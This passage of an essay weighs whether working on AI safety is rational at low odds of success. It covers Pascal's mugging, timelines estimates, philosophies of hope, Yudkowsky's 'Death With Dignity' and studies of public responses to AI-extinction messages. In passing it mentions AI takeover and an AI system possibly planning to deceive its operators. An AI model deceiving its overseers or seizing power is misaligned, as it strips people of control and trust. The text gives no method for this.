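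The AI wager can be abused in the same way. If the future might contain trillions of trillions of people, a one in a billion chance that control is still recoverable could oblige everyone to spend their lives trying to recover it. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* comes close to this argument. It multiplies a small chance by the value of a cosmic civilisation, and estimates that the expected value of trying is similar to that of saving a planetary civilisation.

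Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, replied that the probabilities in most work on AI safety are far too large to raise the problem of Pascal's mugging. People routinely act on risks of 1 in a million, in aviation safety and asteroid defence for example, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis proposes 1 in a million as a conservative threshold, and argues that the problem is unlikely to apply to reducing a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* bases the limit on what people can think about clearly. They can cope with 1 in 100 and, with practice, 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they mostly confuse themselves.

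Whether the effort clears the threshold can depend on whether one counts the probability added by the whole group or by each person. In the gloomier version of the example, the whole effort adds 0.06 of a percentage point, or about 1 in 1,700, which is well above the threshold of one in a million. But if 10,000 people share the work equally, each adds about 1 in 17 million, which is below the threshold. Lewis's list of ordinary cases includes voting, where a single person is also very unlikely to change the result. It would be odd to call an effort sensible as a whole but irrational for every person in it, so the collective figure seems the better one. This argument doesn't help someone who is acting alone, or whose contribution makes no difference because everyone else has already left.

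A second reply is that the wager doesn't need astronomical stakes, which pessimists may not be able to justify anyway. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of human extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries, but at 20% it is worth only four, since humanity probably won't last long even if it survives the next danger. Someone who is very pessimistic about existential risk can assign the future enormous value only if she thinks the risk will fall sharply once the present danger is over. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is poor.

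Suppose that Thorstad is right, and that after this century humanity will face a 20% risk of extinction in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth five centuries in expectation, counting the present one. If the population stays at eight billion, that is 4 trillion years of human life. The results for the wager are:

| Chance that the outcome is open | Expected gain from adding two points in open worlds |
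|---|---|
| 30% | 24 billion years of life |
| 3% | 2.4 billion years of life |
| 1 in a billion | 80 years of life |

If 10,000 people work for ten years, they spend 100,000 years of their lives. That is trivial compared with the expected gain if the chance of recovery is 30% or 3%, but far more than the expected gain if the chance is one in a billion. With modest stakes, then, the wager sensibly justifies effort when the chance is a few per cent but not when it is absurdly small.

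A number like 3% still needs a basis. It deserves some weight if it reflects real disagreement among informed people about whether control is recoverable. But if someone merely says "you can't prove that it's less than one in a billion", the number is invented, and the true chance could be a thousand times smaller.

### Working where effort counts most

People can use the same arithmetic to decide which open worlds to prepare for. In the discussion where he mentioned the black hole, Kokotajlo also considered "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that alert people before a fatal one. He thought that if humanity had a 10% chance of success with warning shots and a 1% chance without them, he would probably do more good by concentrating on worlds with them.

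Effort doesn't always achieve more where success is more likely, since it achieves nothing in a world that is already safe. Kokotajlo's conclusion follows if each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Multiplying the odds by 1.1 raises a 1% chance by 0.1 percentage points, a 10% chance by 0.9, a 50% chance by 2.4 and a 99% chance by 0.1. Effort therefore achieves most when success and failure are about equally likely. It achieves about nine times as much at 10% as at 1%, so he should concentrate on worlds with warning shots unless they are less than a ninth as likely as worlds without them.

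People have mostly used this reasoning about timelines, meaning how long it will be before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Cotton-Barratt made an early formal case in 2015 for working on the possibility that human-level AI would come within 20 years, which he and most others then thought unlikely. He compared it with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so an extra year of work is worth more on a problem that will receive little work overall. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians:

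- AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to AI soon, because people can see near problems more clearly.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the unlikely scenario was about three times as valuable. But in a second model, where work done today attracts more workers in future, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. The colleagues also disagreed so widely that the first model gives 0.12 with all their lowest estimates and 153 with all their highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario was better by several orders of magnitude, and that there was a weak case for more work on AI soon.

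Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor consider a further factor in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026): the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, which may differ between scenarios. They estimate that this future would be 30–50% better if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. They think experienced researchers who can start now probably could, while funders probably couldn't. They also admit that they might easily have reached the opposite ranking if they had made the estimates on a different day.

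The best world to prepare for also differs from person to person. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* describes newcomers who come to believe AI is near and drop everything to work on it, although many lack the experience to achieve much in the time they think is left. They may have the most influence in worlds where AI arrives later.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, warns against favouring one scenario so heavily that we ignore the rest. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes about five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He had once thought there was no time to write another. He recommends that governments hedge against AI arriving early, but worries that specialists may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it.

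Betting that powerful AI will arrive early can also help bring it about. One reader of Ord's essay complained that Anthropic and others had decided that, because powerful AI might come soon, they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and had then pushed the forefront forward. Another reader replied that these companies exist to build such systems and would do so whatever their justification. If the first reader is right, acting on the assumption of an early arrival changed the probabilities on which the bet was based.

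### Too many convenient assumptions

People can easily slip from giving a world extra weight to assuming that it is the real one. A commenter on Ladish's post summarised Yudkowsky's worry that people facing terrible odds assume they are in a world where their plan could work, and that after a couple of such assumptions they are living in a fantasy. The commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that one can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea.

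Multiplying the probabilities shows why. Suppose a plan works only if AI takes at least another ten years (30% likely), the major governments cooperate (20%) and present safety methods are good enough for much stronger systems (20%). Each assumption might be a reasonable gamble by itself, but if they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 1.2%. If the plan adds ten percentage points to the chance of success when they all hold, it adds 0.12 of a point overall. A more modest plan that adds only half a point, but does so in all the open worlds of the original example, adds 0.15. Someone who forgot the three assumptions would compare ten points with half a point and judge the first plan twenty times better.

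The assumptions may support each other, which makes the plan more realistic. Governments that cooperate, for instance, are more likely to slow development down. But each assumption still lowers the probability that all of them hold, unless it is certain given the rest.

Ladish's defence was that some unlikely things have to happen for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even while doubting that the others will come together in time. The arithmetic supports him. If success requires three independent things with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, the chance of all three is 1%, and someone who raises the last from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance to 2%. Because she included the other two probabilities, she can see that she has added only one percentage point. If she had assumed that the other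 two things would go right, she would have thought she had added ten.

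## Philosophy: acting on a chance one does not believe in

The wager can give someone a good reason to work on a problem she expects never to solve. *On expected utility, part 2* defends choices of this kind. A rescuer who can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000 may reasonably take the chance. Doing so saves ten lives on average, even though she will almost certainly save nobody. One reader objected that in a real emergency nobody can be sure the chance is as high as 1%.

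A perfectly calm reasoner who trusted the figure would need no more than this. Most people find it hard to work for years on something they expect to fail, and are tempted to make the work easier by deciding that it will succeed. Philosophers have looked for ways to keep going without doing that. A useful test of each is whether it would help a safety researcher who puts humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at 1%.

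### Belief and acceptance

In 1992 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each distinguished believing something from accepting it. For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. People have little direct control over their beliefs, but they can choose what to accept.

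Philip Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, illustrates this with an example, citing Bratman. A homeowner agrees a price of $100,000 with a builder and believes the work will cost about that much. The usual advice is to plan as if it will cost $110,000. She can follow this advice without changing her belief, and it keeps her plans steady, so she doesn't start shopping for better furniture if some material becomes cheaper one morning.

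The homeowner's assumption is good for setting a budget but bad for other purposes. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, for example, she should bet based on what she believes the bill will be.

The researcher can use acceptance in the same limited way. When she plans her working day, she can take it as a premise that the problem is solvable. But suppose a government asks her whether to replace its present approach with an international halt. She thinks the chance of survival is 1% under the present approach and would be 5% under a halt, a fivefold improvement. If she carried over her working premise and treated the present approach as having a 50% chance, she would advise against the halt.

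### James and beliefs that help to make themselves true

The philosopher William James thought that people may sometimes go further and believe without sufficient evidence. *The Will to Believe* was a reply to W. K. Clifford, who had written that doing so is wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one". James defended it only where the intellect cannot settle the question and the choice is "genuine". A choice is genuine when both options seem like real possibilities to the person choosing, she cannot avoid the choice, and it is momentous, like whether to accept a place on a polar expedition that nobody will offer her again.

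Whether to work on AI safety is a choice of this kind for the researcher, because putting off the decision has the same effect as staying out. The belief that humanity will survive is different, because she has looked at the evidence and put the chance at 1%, so her intellect has not left the question open. Someone who had no idea of the odds might say that it was open. James also admitted that people can't believe whatever they like at will, and gave the example of a man roaring with rheumatism, who can't make himself believe that he is well.

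James's argument is strongest when believing something helps make it true. In his *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, a climber in the Alps can escape only by a dangerous leap unlike any he has tried. Confidence steadies his feet, while doubt makes him hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling. If confidence raised his chance of success from 30% to 80%, it would usually prove justified.

The researcher's position is worse. Even if her confidence spread to others and doubled humanity's chance of survival, that chance would be only 2%. Her belief that humanity will survive would have made survival more likely, but it would still very probably be false.

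James also gave a social example. A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers, because the robbers count on each other and each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers all believed that the whole carriage would rise, they would rise, and nobody would attempt to rob trains. The passengers are in the same position as the campaign that needs 61 of 101 supporters. Shared confidence can be worth much more than private confidence in such cases, since a passenger who is the only one to believe this will get no help when he stands up. The example applies to the parts of the AI problem that depend on companies and governments trusting each other. But whether a technical method works is a question about nature, and James said that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth".

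### Pettit's hope

For Pettit, wanting something and thinking it possible is only a superficial kind of hope. Fuller hope means acting as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, to avoid losing heart. He calls this "cognitive resolve" and compares it with the caution of a homeowner who protects her budget by acting on a more pessimistic figure than the one she believes. The hopeful person instead acts on a more optimistic figure than she believes, so that she keeps the will to act.

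Pettit suggests that Mr Spock from *Star Trek* could work steadily towards a goal with a 10% chance of success, but that most people find such odds depressing, try less hard and so make the odds worse. Hope allows them to "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". On this account, if despair spread through the researcher's field and cut the chance of survival from 1% to 0.5%, hope could restore it to 1% but not raise it to 10%.

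Some philosophers have thought that to seriously decide to do something, one must believe that one will do it, which would make it impossible to commit honestly to very difficult goals. Catherine Rioux argues that hope can take the place of that belief. But Darrel Moellendorf, in *Hope and Reasons*, holds that people are permitted to hope only if they have adequate reasons for it. Our researcher meets that condition if her 1% reflects particular ways in which things could go right, but not if she chose 1% over 0% out of politeness.

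### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the same problem in his "Death With Dignity" post of 1 April 2022. MIRI, which Soares now leads, later moved to public campaigning. In the post, Yudkowsky declared that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, meaning how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and would barely try. He wrote that research into the inner workings of AI models might at best let somebody warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would go ahead anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and rivals would be close behind. If the more careful companies held back, another would destroy the world about a year later.

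Yudkowsky saw that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chance of survival still leaves it at 0% after rounding. He proposed that people instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view, it is more dignified for managers to ignore a well-founded warning than for nobody to have tried to find out about the danger. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance adds one point, no matter how small the chance was.

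Aiming for dignity doesn't mean giving up. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means refusing to fight a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky replies that refusing would hardly raise the log odds of survival. He also expects to be wrong about many things, occasionally in humanity's favour. A lucky surprise would help only people who had done the groundwork and could still see their situation accurately, so aiming for dignity is also the best preparation for one, though he immediately warns readers not to set their hearts on such a surprise.

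Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, many readers were confused about how much of it Yudkowsky meant. A colleague at MIRI wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, saying that only two parts were jokes. One was the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, although a belief about the odds isn't a strategy. The other was the final answer, in which Yudkowsky cheerfully agrees that the whole post was an April Fool's joke. The pessimism was sincere, though the "0%" was not literal. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's view. Of the five MIRI researchers who answered a survey a year earlier, three put the danger at 70% or below, and the other two put it at 96% and 98%.

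*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three options for someone who cares about survival but sees no decent chance of it. She can change her psychology, which is ideal but very hard. She can change her beliefs, which the summary calls "hope". Or she can change her goal, as Yudkowsky proposes. According to the summary, changing the goal is better than changing a belief, because one false belief leads to others through inference. Hope in Pettit's sense avoids this danger too, because the hopeful person keeps her belief and changes the premise she acts on. But a new goal can lead to different decisions from the old one, and in this case one can work out when.

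### Log odds and probability

If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and doubling the odds adds one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% | 1 to 499,999 | −18.93 |
| 0.02% | 1 to 4,999 | −12.29 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.61 |
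| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Log odds rise whenever probability rises. If the researcher must choose between a project certain to lift the chance from 1% to 1.5% and one certain to lift it to 2%, the second is better on both measures.

Log odds have an advantage over percentage points when people disagree about the danger. Suppose a breakthrough persuades a pessimist to lower the risk of disaster from 99% to 98%, and an optimist to lower it from 20% to 10%. In percentage points, the optimist thinks it achieved ten times as much as the pessimist does. In log odds, the reductions are 1.0 bits for the pessimist and 1.2 for the optimist, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough achieved and disagree mainly about how much remains to be done.

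The two measures can give different results for gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.02%, and a plan has an even chance of raising it to 2% or cutting it to 0.0002%. With the plan, the expected log odds in bits are the average of −5.61 and −18.93, or −12.27, almost the same as the −12.29 without it. The expected probability is the average of 2% and 0.0002%, or about 1%, fifty times the starting figure. Someone who counts probability will therefore want the plan very much, even though it hardly matters to someone who counts bits.

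Probability is the measure that matters for survival. If a million worlds in this position all declined the gamble, about 200 would survive, and if they all took it, about 10,000 would. The standard theory of rational choice gives the same answer. *VNM expected utility theory* explains John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that anyone whose choices obey four reasonable-seeming axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some function. If the only possible outcomes are survival, worth 1, and extinction, worth 0, that expected value is the probability of survival.

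Not everybody accepts the axioms. In *Gambling with Death*, Stefánsson (2017) rejects the rule that a given change in the risk of a bad outcome has the same value whatever the initial risk. One could agree with him and still find it strange to maximise log odds, because a rise from 0.0002% to 0.02% then counts about as much as a rise from 0.02% to 2%, even though the second adds a hundred times as much to the chance of survival.

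Maximising expected log odds would even give people a reason to avoid the truth. Suppose the researcher thinks that the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, which averages 0.55%, and a test would tell her which. Taking the test would not change the world, but it would lower her expected log odds by about 0.8 of a bit, so she would refuse it, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky was urging.

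He had called log odds a unit of measurement, and people measure wealth in dollars without thinking every dollar equally valuable. A defence in the comments under the post treated log odds as a guide to short-term choices and probability as the final aim. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, because a loss would leave her unable to make the later ones.

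How well this works depends on how much later progress one expects. If later work will multiply the odds of survival by 100 whichever way the gamble goes, the chance of survival ends at about 2% without the gamble and averages about 34% with it. If later work will multiply the odds by 10,000, the chance ends at about 67% without the gamble and averages about 51% with it. The two are equal when later work would bring the chance to 50% without the gamble. So caution about log odds suits someone who expects enormous improvement, which was hardly Yudkowsky's view. He seems to have used probability to decide how hard to work himself. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, where effort changes the probability most, and was now trying a little less hard.

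### The case against ruthless plans

On these figures, a true pessimist should be attracted to gambles. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason other than the unit to object to desperate schemes, and his main reason is that he doesn't believe the figures.

If the chance of survival starts at 0.02%, the gamble raises it as long as the good outcome is more than about 1% likely. A planner who thinks that outcome is 50% likely could be overestimating by a factor of almost fifty and still be right to go ahead. Yudkowsky thought errors of this size were normal in an untested field full of forces working against the planner. He would give a scheme perhaps a 50% chance in practice if it looked certain to work even to him, and no chance if it looked 40% likely to somebody.

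He added that people who answer every objection with "otherwise we're all dead anyway" tend to produce harmful schemes, because they stop listening to reasons the schemes would fail. Desperate projects also take money and people away from the patient work that would let humanity benefit from a lucky surprise. Any such surprise is unlikely to be the one a given plan depends on.

He used the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor to explain why ethical rules should survive in an emergency. A person who is good at thinking about consequences sees at once that the robbery would reduce trust and encourage imitators. He thought anyone who considers only the poor people it would help should stop calculating and follow ordinary moral feeling. Breaking one's ethics might at least be arguable if it were really going to save the world, he thought, but it makes no sense to break them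 and then fail as well.

It goes too far to claim that a plan that looks 40% likely to work has no chance. Applied consistently, that claim would rule out most safety research, which is also untested. Desperate schemes differ from such research mainly in the damage they do when they fail, which can include discrediting everyone who shares the cause. Yudkowsky's point about trust is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. In almost any world where humanity recovers, people will have to believe each other's warnings and promises at short notice, and they won't believe those who lied earlier.

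### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted nearly all of this but disliked the name. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he wrote that his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He had looked up "dying with dignity" and found articles about terminally ill patients ending their lives, which made him think of someone peaceful and resigned. His card player stays alert for her outs until the game is over.

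Readers reacted to Yudkowsky's post too differently for any one slogan to suit them all. One wrote that it had brought them to tears, and another that it had helped convince them to start working on alignment. A reader of Ladish's reply had needed a period of mourning but didn't want to feel that way throughout every working day. These are self-reports from a few people who chose to share them, so they can't show which framing works better.

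The framing can also change which plans people choose. In a card game, the worst win is better than the best loss, so a losing player can ignore how badly she loses. One of Ladish's readers pointed out that real life may not work this way. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of keeping control, a 30% chance of losing it and surviving in a diminished state, and a 69% chance of extinction. A drastic plan would change these to 1.5%, 20% and 78.5%. If keeping control is worth 100, diminished survival 20 and extinction nothing, the present course is worth 7 and the plan 5.5. A player who looks only at her outs picks the plan because it raises the chance of keeping control by half, and she overlooks the ten-point drop in the chance of diminished survival.

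Planning for the outs also misleads when the most likely out is that one's pessimism is mistaken. The researcher might have reached 1% by giving her gloomy picture a 2% chance of being wrong, and humanity an even chance if it is. All her hope then lies in worlds where things are better than they look, and in those worlds sensible, ordinary work has a good chance of succeeding and a reckless plan could destroy a lot. Another reader compared this to tidying a computer program's code when you don't know where the bugs are.

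### Self-deception and public confidence

Pettit argues that acting on a figure one doesn't believe is closer to make-believe than to self-deception, and that the hopeful person can say openly what she is doing and why. The homeowner isn't deceived about her builder, and the researcher isn't deceived if she would still give 1% when asked for her estimate.

He is less convincing about evidence. He allows that a hopeful person may refuse to hear all the bad news, because her hope is a "frail reed" that might not survive it. This is reasonable for a patient who would rather not see the survival statistics for her illness, since her doctors can read them. But the researcher is in the doctors' position. If she stops reading discouraging results, she will keep using methods that have already failed, and nobody else may be checking. She can protect her hope by choosing when to read the results,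 but her job requires her to read them.

If she also speaks in public as if she were confident, and this hides her estimate, Pettit's own defence counts against her, because he excuses hope by saying that the hopeful person is prepared to admit what she is doing. Other people would also act on her forecast. A student may choose a career because of it, and a government may decide that it doesn't need an emergency plan. Yudkowsky rejected comforting lies for a similar reason, although he also advised against wailing in the streets, which makes an accurate belief look hysterical. He thought that people in any world that survived would have talked about the danger plainly, even at the risk of frightening some listeners.

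Groups can share confidence honestly. Pettit describes members of a group ceremonially agreeing to act as if the others will do their part and the effort will succeed. A captain who tells her team before a match that they are going to win deceives nobody, because everyone present knows she is encouraging them. The same remark would be a lie if she made it to someone about to bet his savings on the result.

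The researcher can be honest without stating only the "1%", which could help drive others away. If she thinks the chance is 1% on the present course and 5% with an international halt, she can truthfully say both, giving a conditional warning like Russell's. She can also promise to keep working and ask others to join her, as a passenger on James's train might shout for everyone to stand up without claiming to know that they will. The duty of accuracy applies equally to pessimists who round 1% down to "we're doomed" because it sounds more urgent and to optimists who round it up.

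## Experiments on messages about AI extinction

A pessimist who sees a 1% chance of survival but says "we're doomed" because it sounds more urgent is guessing that gloomier messages get more people to act. They might make people give up instead. A declaration of defeat is self-fulfilling only if people believe it and then try less hard. Researchers can test both steps by showing people different messages and recording what they think and do afterwards.

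Most of these experiments use extinction framing, which presents AI risk mainly as a threat to human survival. Such a message can be very pessimistic and still leave people something to do. For example, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, which leaves open the option of not building it. None of the studies below was designed to test the fatalist message that it is already too late, so they provide only indirect evidence about fatalism.

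### What people already believe

Most people who hear these messages are already worried about AI. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, while 7% disagreed (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

The 84% probably overstates how firmly people hold this view. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. This statement also combines two claims, so a voter who thought the risk was serious but that nothing could be done about it had no good way to answer.

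The institute also made voters choose between policies, which is a harder test. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred the standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only choices were the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Most voters prefer standards when offered them, so a campaigner who quoted only the last result would overstate public support for halting development.

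British polls are similar. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), an April survey, found that two-thirds of the public want AI companies closely regulated even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In *UK Compass*, another 2026 poll, 65% of adults said AI is developing too fast.

These answers don't show how many people are fatalists. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults that comes slightly closer, although it covers people's own use of AI, which is very different from control of the industry. In the survey, 70% thought that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible, yet 42% deliberately limited their own use. Since those figures add up to 112%, at least 12% must be limiting their use despite thinking that AI is difficult or impossible to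 avoid.

Some people think years of warnings have worn the public out. One widely repeated figure has concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has held steady at around 60%. Both claims come from a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries, but only once, in June 2025, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier survey, which may have covered other countries or worded the question differently. Trippenbach and colleagues also rely on an earlier survey, which the British government published in 2023.

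Neither figure establishes a trend, which would require asking comparable samples in the same countries the same question in several different years. The AI Policy Institute's 84% is higher than either of the recent figures, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording.

Many people are concerned about AI, but most don't consider it a priority. Respondents to the Seismic survey ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Campaigners therefore want to know which warnings would turn this mild concern into action.

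### Which warnings people find compelling

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times and scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

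Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it was the weakest in every group.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that any of them discourages people from acting. Suppose 10% of people would write to their representative about AI without reading any message. If a jobs message raised this to 20% and an extinction message raised it to 15%, the extinction message would rank lower even though it led some people to write. If the jobs message raised it to 11% and the extinction message cut it to 5%, the ranking would be the same, but the extinction message would have halved the number of people writing. The study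 cannot distinguish between these cases because it had no comparison group that saw no message. It also relied on people's own judgement of what would move them, which may be wrong.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. These tendencies would lead listeners to dismiss the warning, whereas a fatalist accepts it and despairs. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. Their results fit the explanation about death rather poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet people preferred them to the existential ones.

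All four authors work for campaign, communications or policy organisations, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. They take extinction risk seriously, but argue that campaigns about everyday harms could win rules on testing and audits that would also protect against catastrophe. A replication by people who have no strategy to promote would be useful.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, used a different method and also found extinction in last place. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

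The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most mobilising one. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction mobilised readers far less than environmental harm did. It doesn't mean that the extinction text moved 14% of its readers, or that it discouraged anyone.

More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

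Social Change Lab applied for funding on Manifund, a website where donors support research and charitable projects. It proposed one experiment in Britain and one in the United States, each with eight conditions, and said it would run only one if it received less money. The 2026 trial was British, and the closest equivalent for Americans is the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues.

The studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in the American study and did only moderately well in the British one. Timing may explain some of this difference, so a ranking of AI harms may not last long. During the British trial, participants expressed more anger about child safety in their written answers in the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

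### Whether a warning changes what people believe

In 2025 Hoes and Gilardi published experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the harms AI is causing now. This counts against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. It also shows that people believe such messages at least to some extent, as they would have to for a declaration of defeat to affect them. But people who become more concerned won't necessarily do more, or less, about the risk.

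Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. People estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, by choosing one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

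The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the effect, since 61% of people didn't change their answer and the average rose by only about six points. Newcomers' answers shifted the most.

| How much they already knew about the argument | Number of people | Gave a higher probability afterwards | Gave a lower one | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
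| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and those who filled in both surveys may have been the most interested. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors. The fall among experts comes from two people.

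One result relevant to fatalism is that the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% before the event to 85% afterwards. On average, the audience became both gloomier and more convinced that the world should act. This may be partly because, in the question about probability, people were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone could answer "above 95%" and still think that governments would step in. Agreeing that something should be a priority also doesn't require a person to do anything about it.

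Learning more about the argument doesn't always make people less worried, although the Harvard table might suggest it does. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Familiarity may have raised the experts' concern, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to study the subject, and some of Field's respondents were professional safety researchers.

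People also need some reason to believe a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July groups heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August groups instead heard about the Hugging Face break-in, which was new to most of them. Many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

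The new script differed in other ways too. For example, it included an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. The summary gives no group sizes or scores, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. It is still reasonable to guess that a real failure persuades people better than an executive's prediction.

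The frightening story did not make the August groups give up, but the script also listed remedies, including emergency off switches and mandatory incident reporting. Even so, some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that governments could enforce them, and some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. In July, participants had backed the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people that extinction is likely.

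A warning that disaster is close can also fail because people don't believe it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group read no date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more worried than those who read that it was far off, and none of the dates did much to change which policies people supported.

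Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. If so, most listeners may also disbelieve someone who announces that it is already too late, which would limit the damage. But the experiment was about jobs and took place more than two years before the Hugging Face incident. People who have heard about that incident may find it easier to believe that control is being lost.

### From belief to action

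Most of these studies measured opinions, which are a poor guide to action, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. AI chatbots talked to people for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. In one experiment, these people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the other, they were 19.7 points more likely.

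The approaches that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

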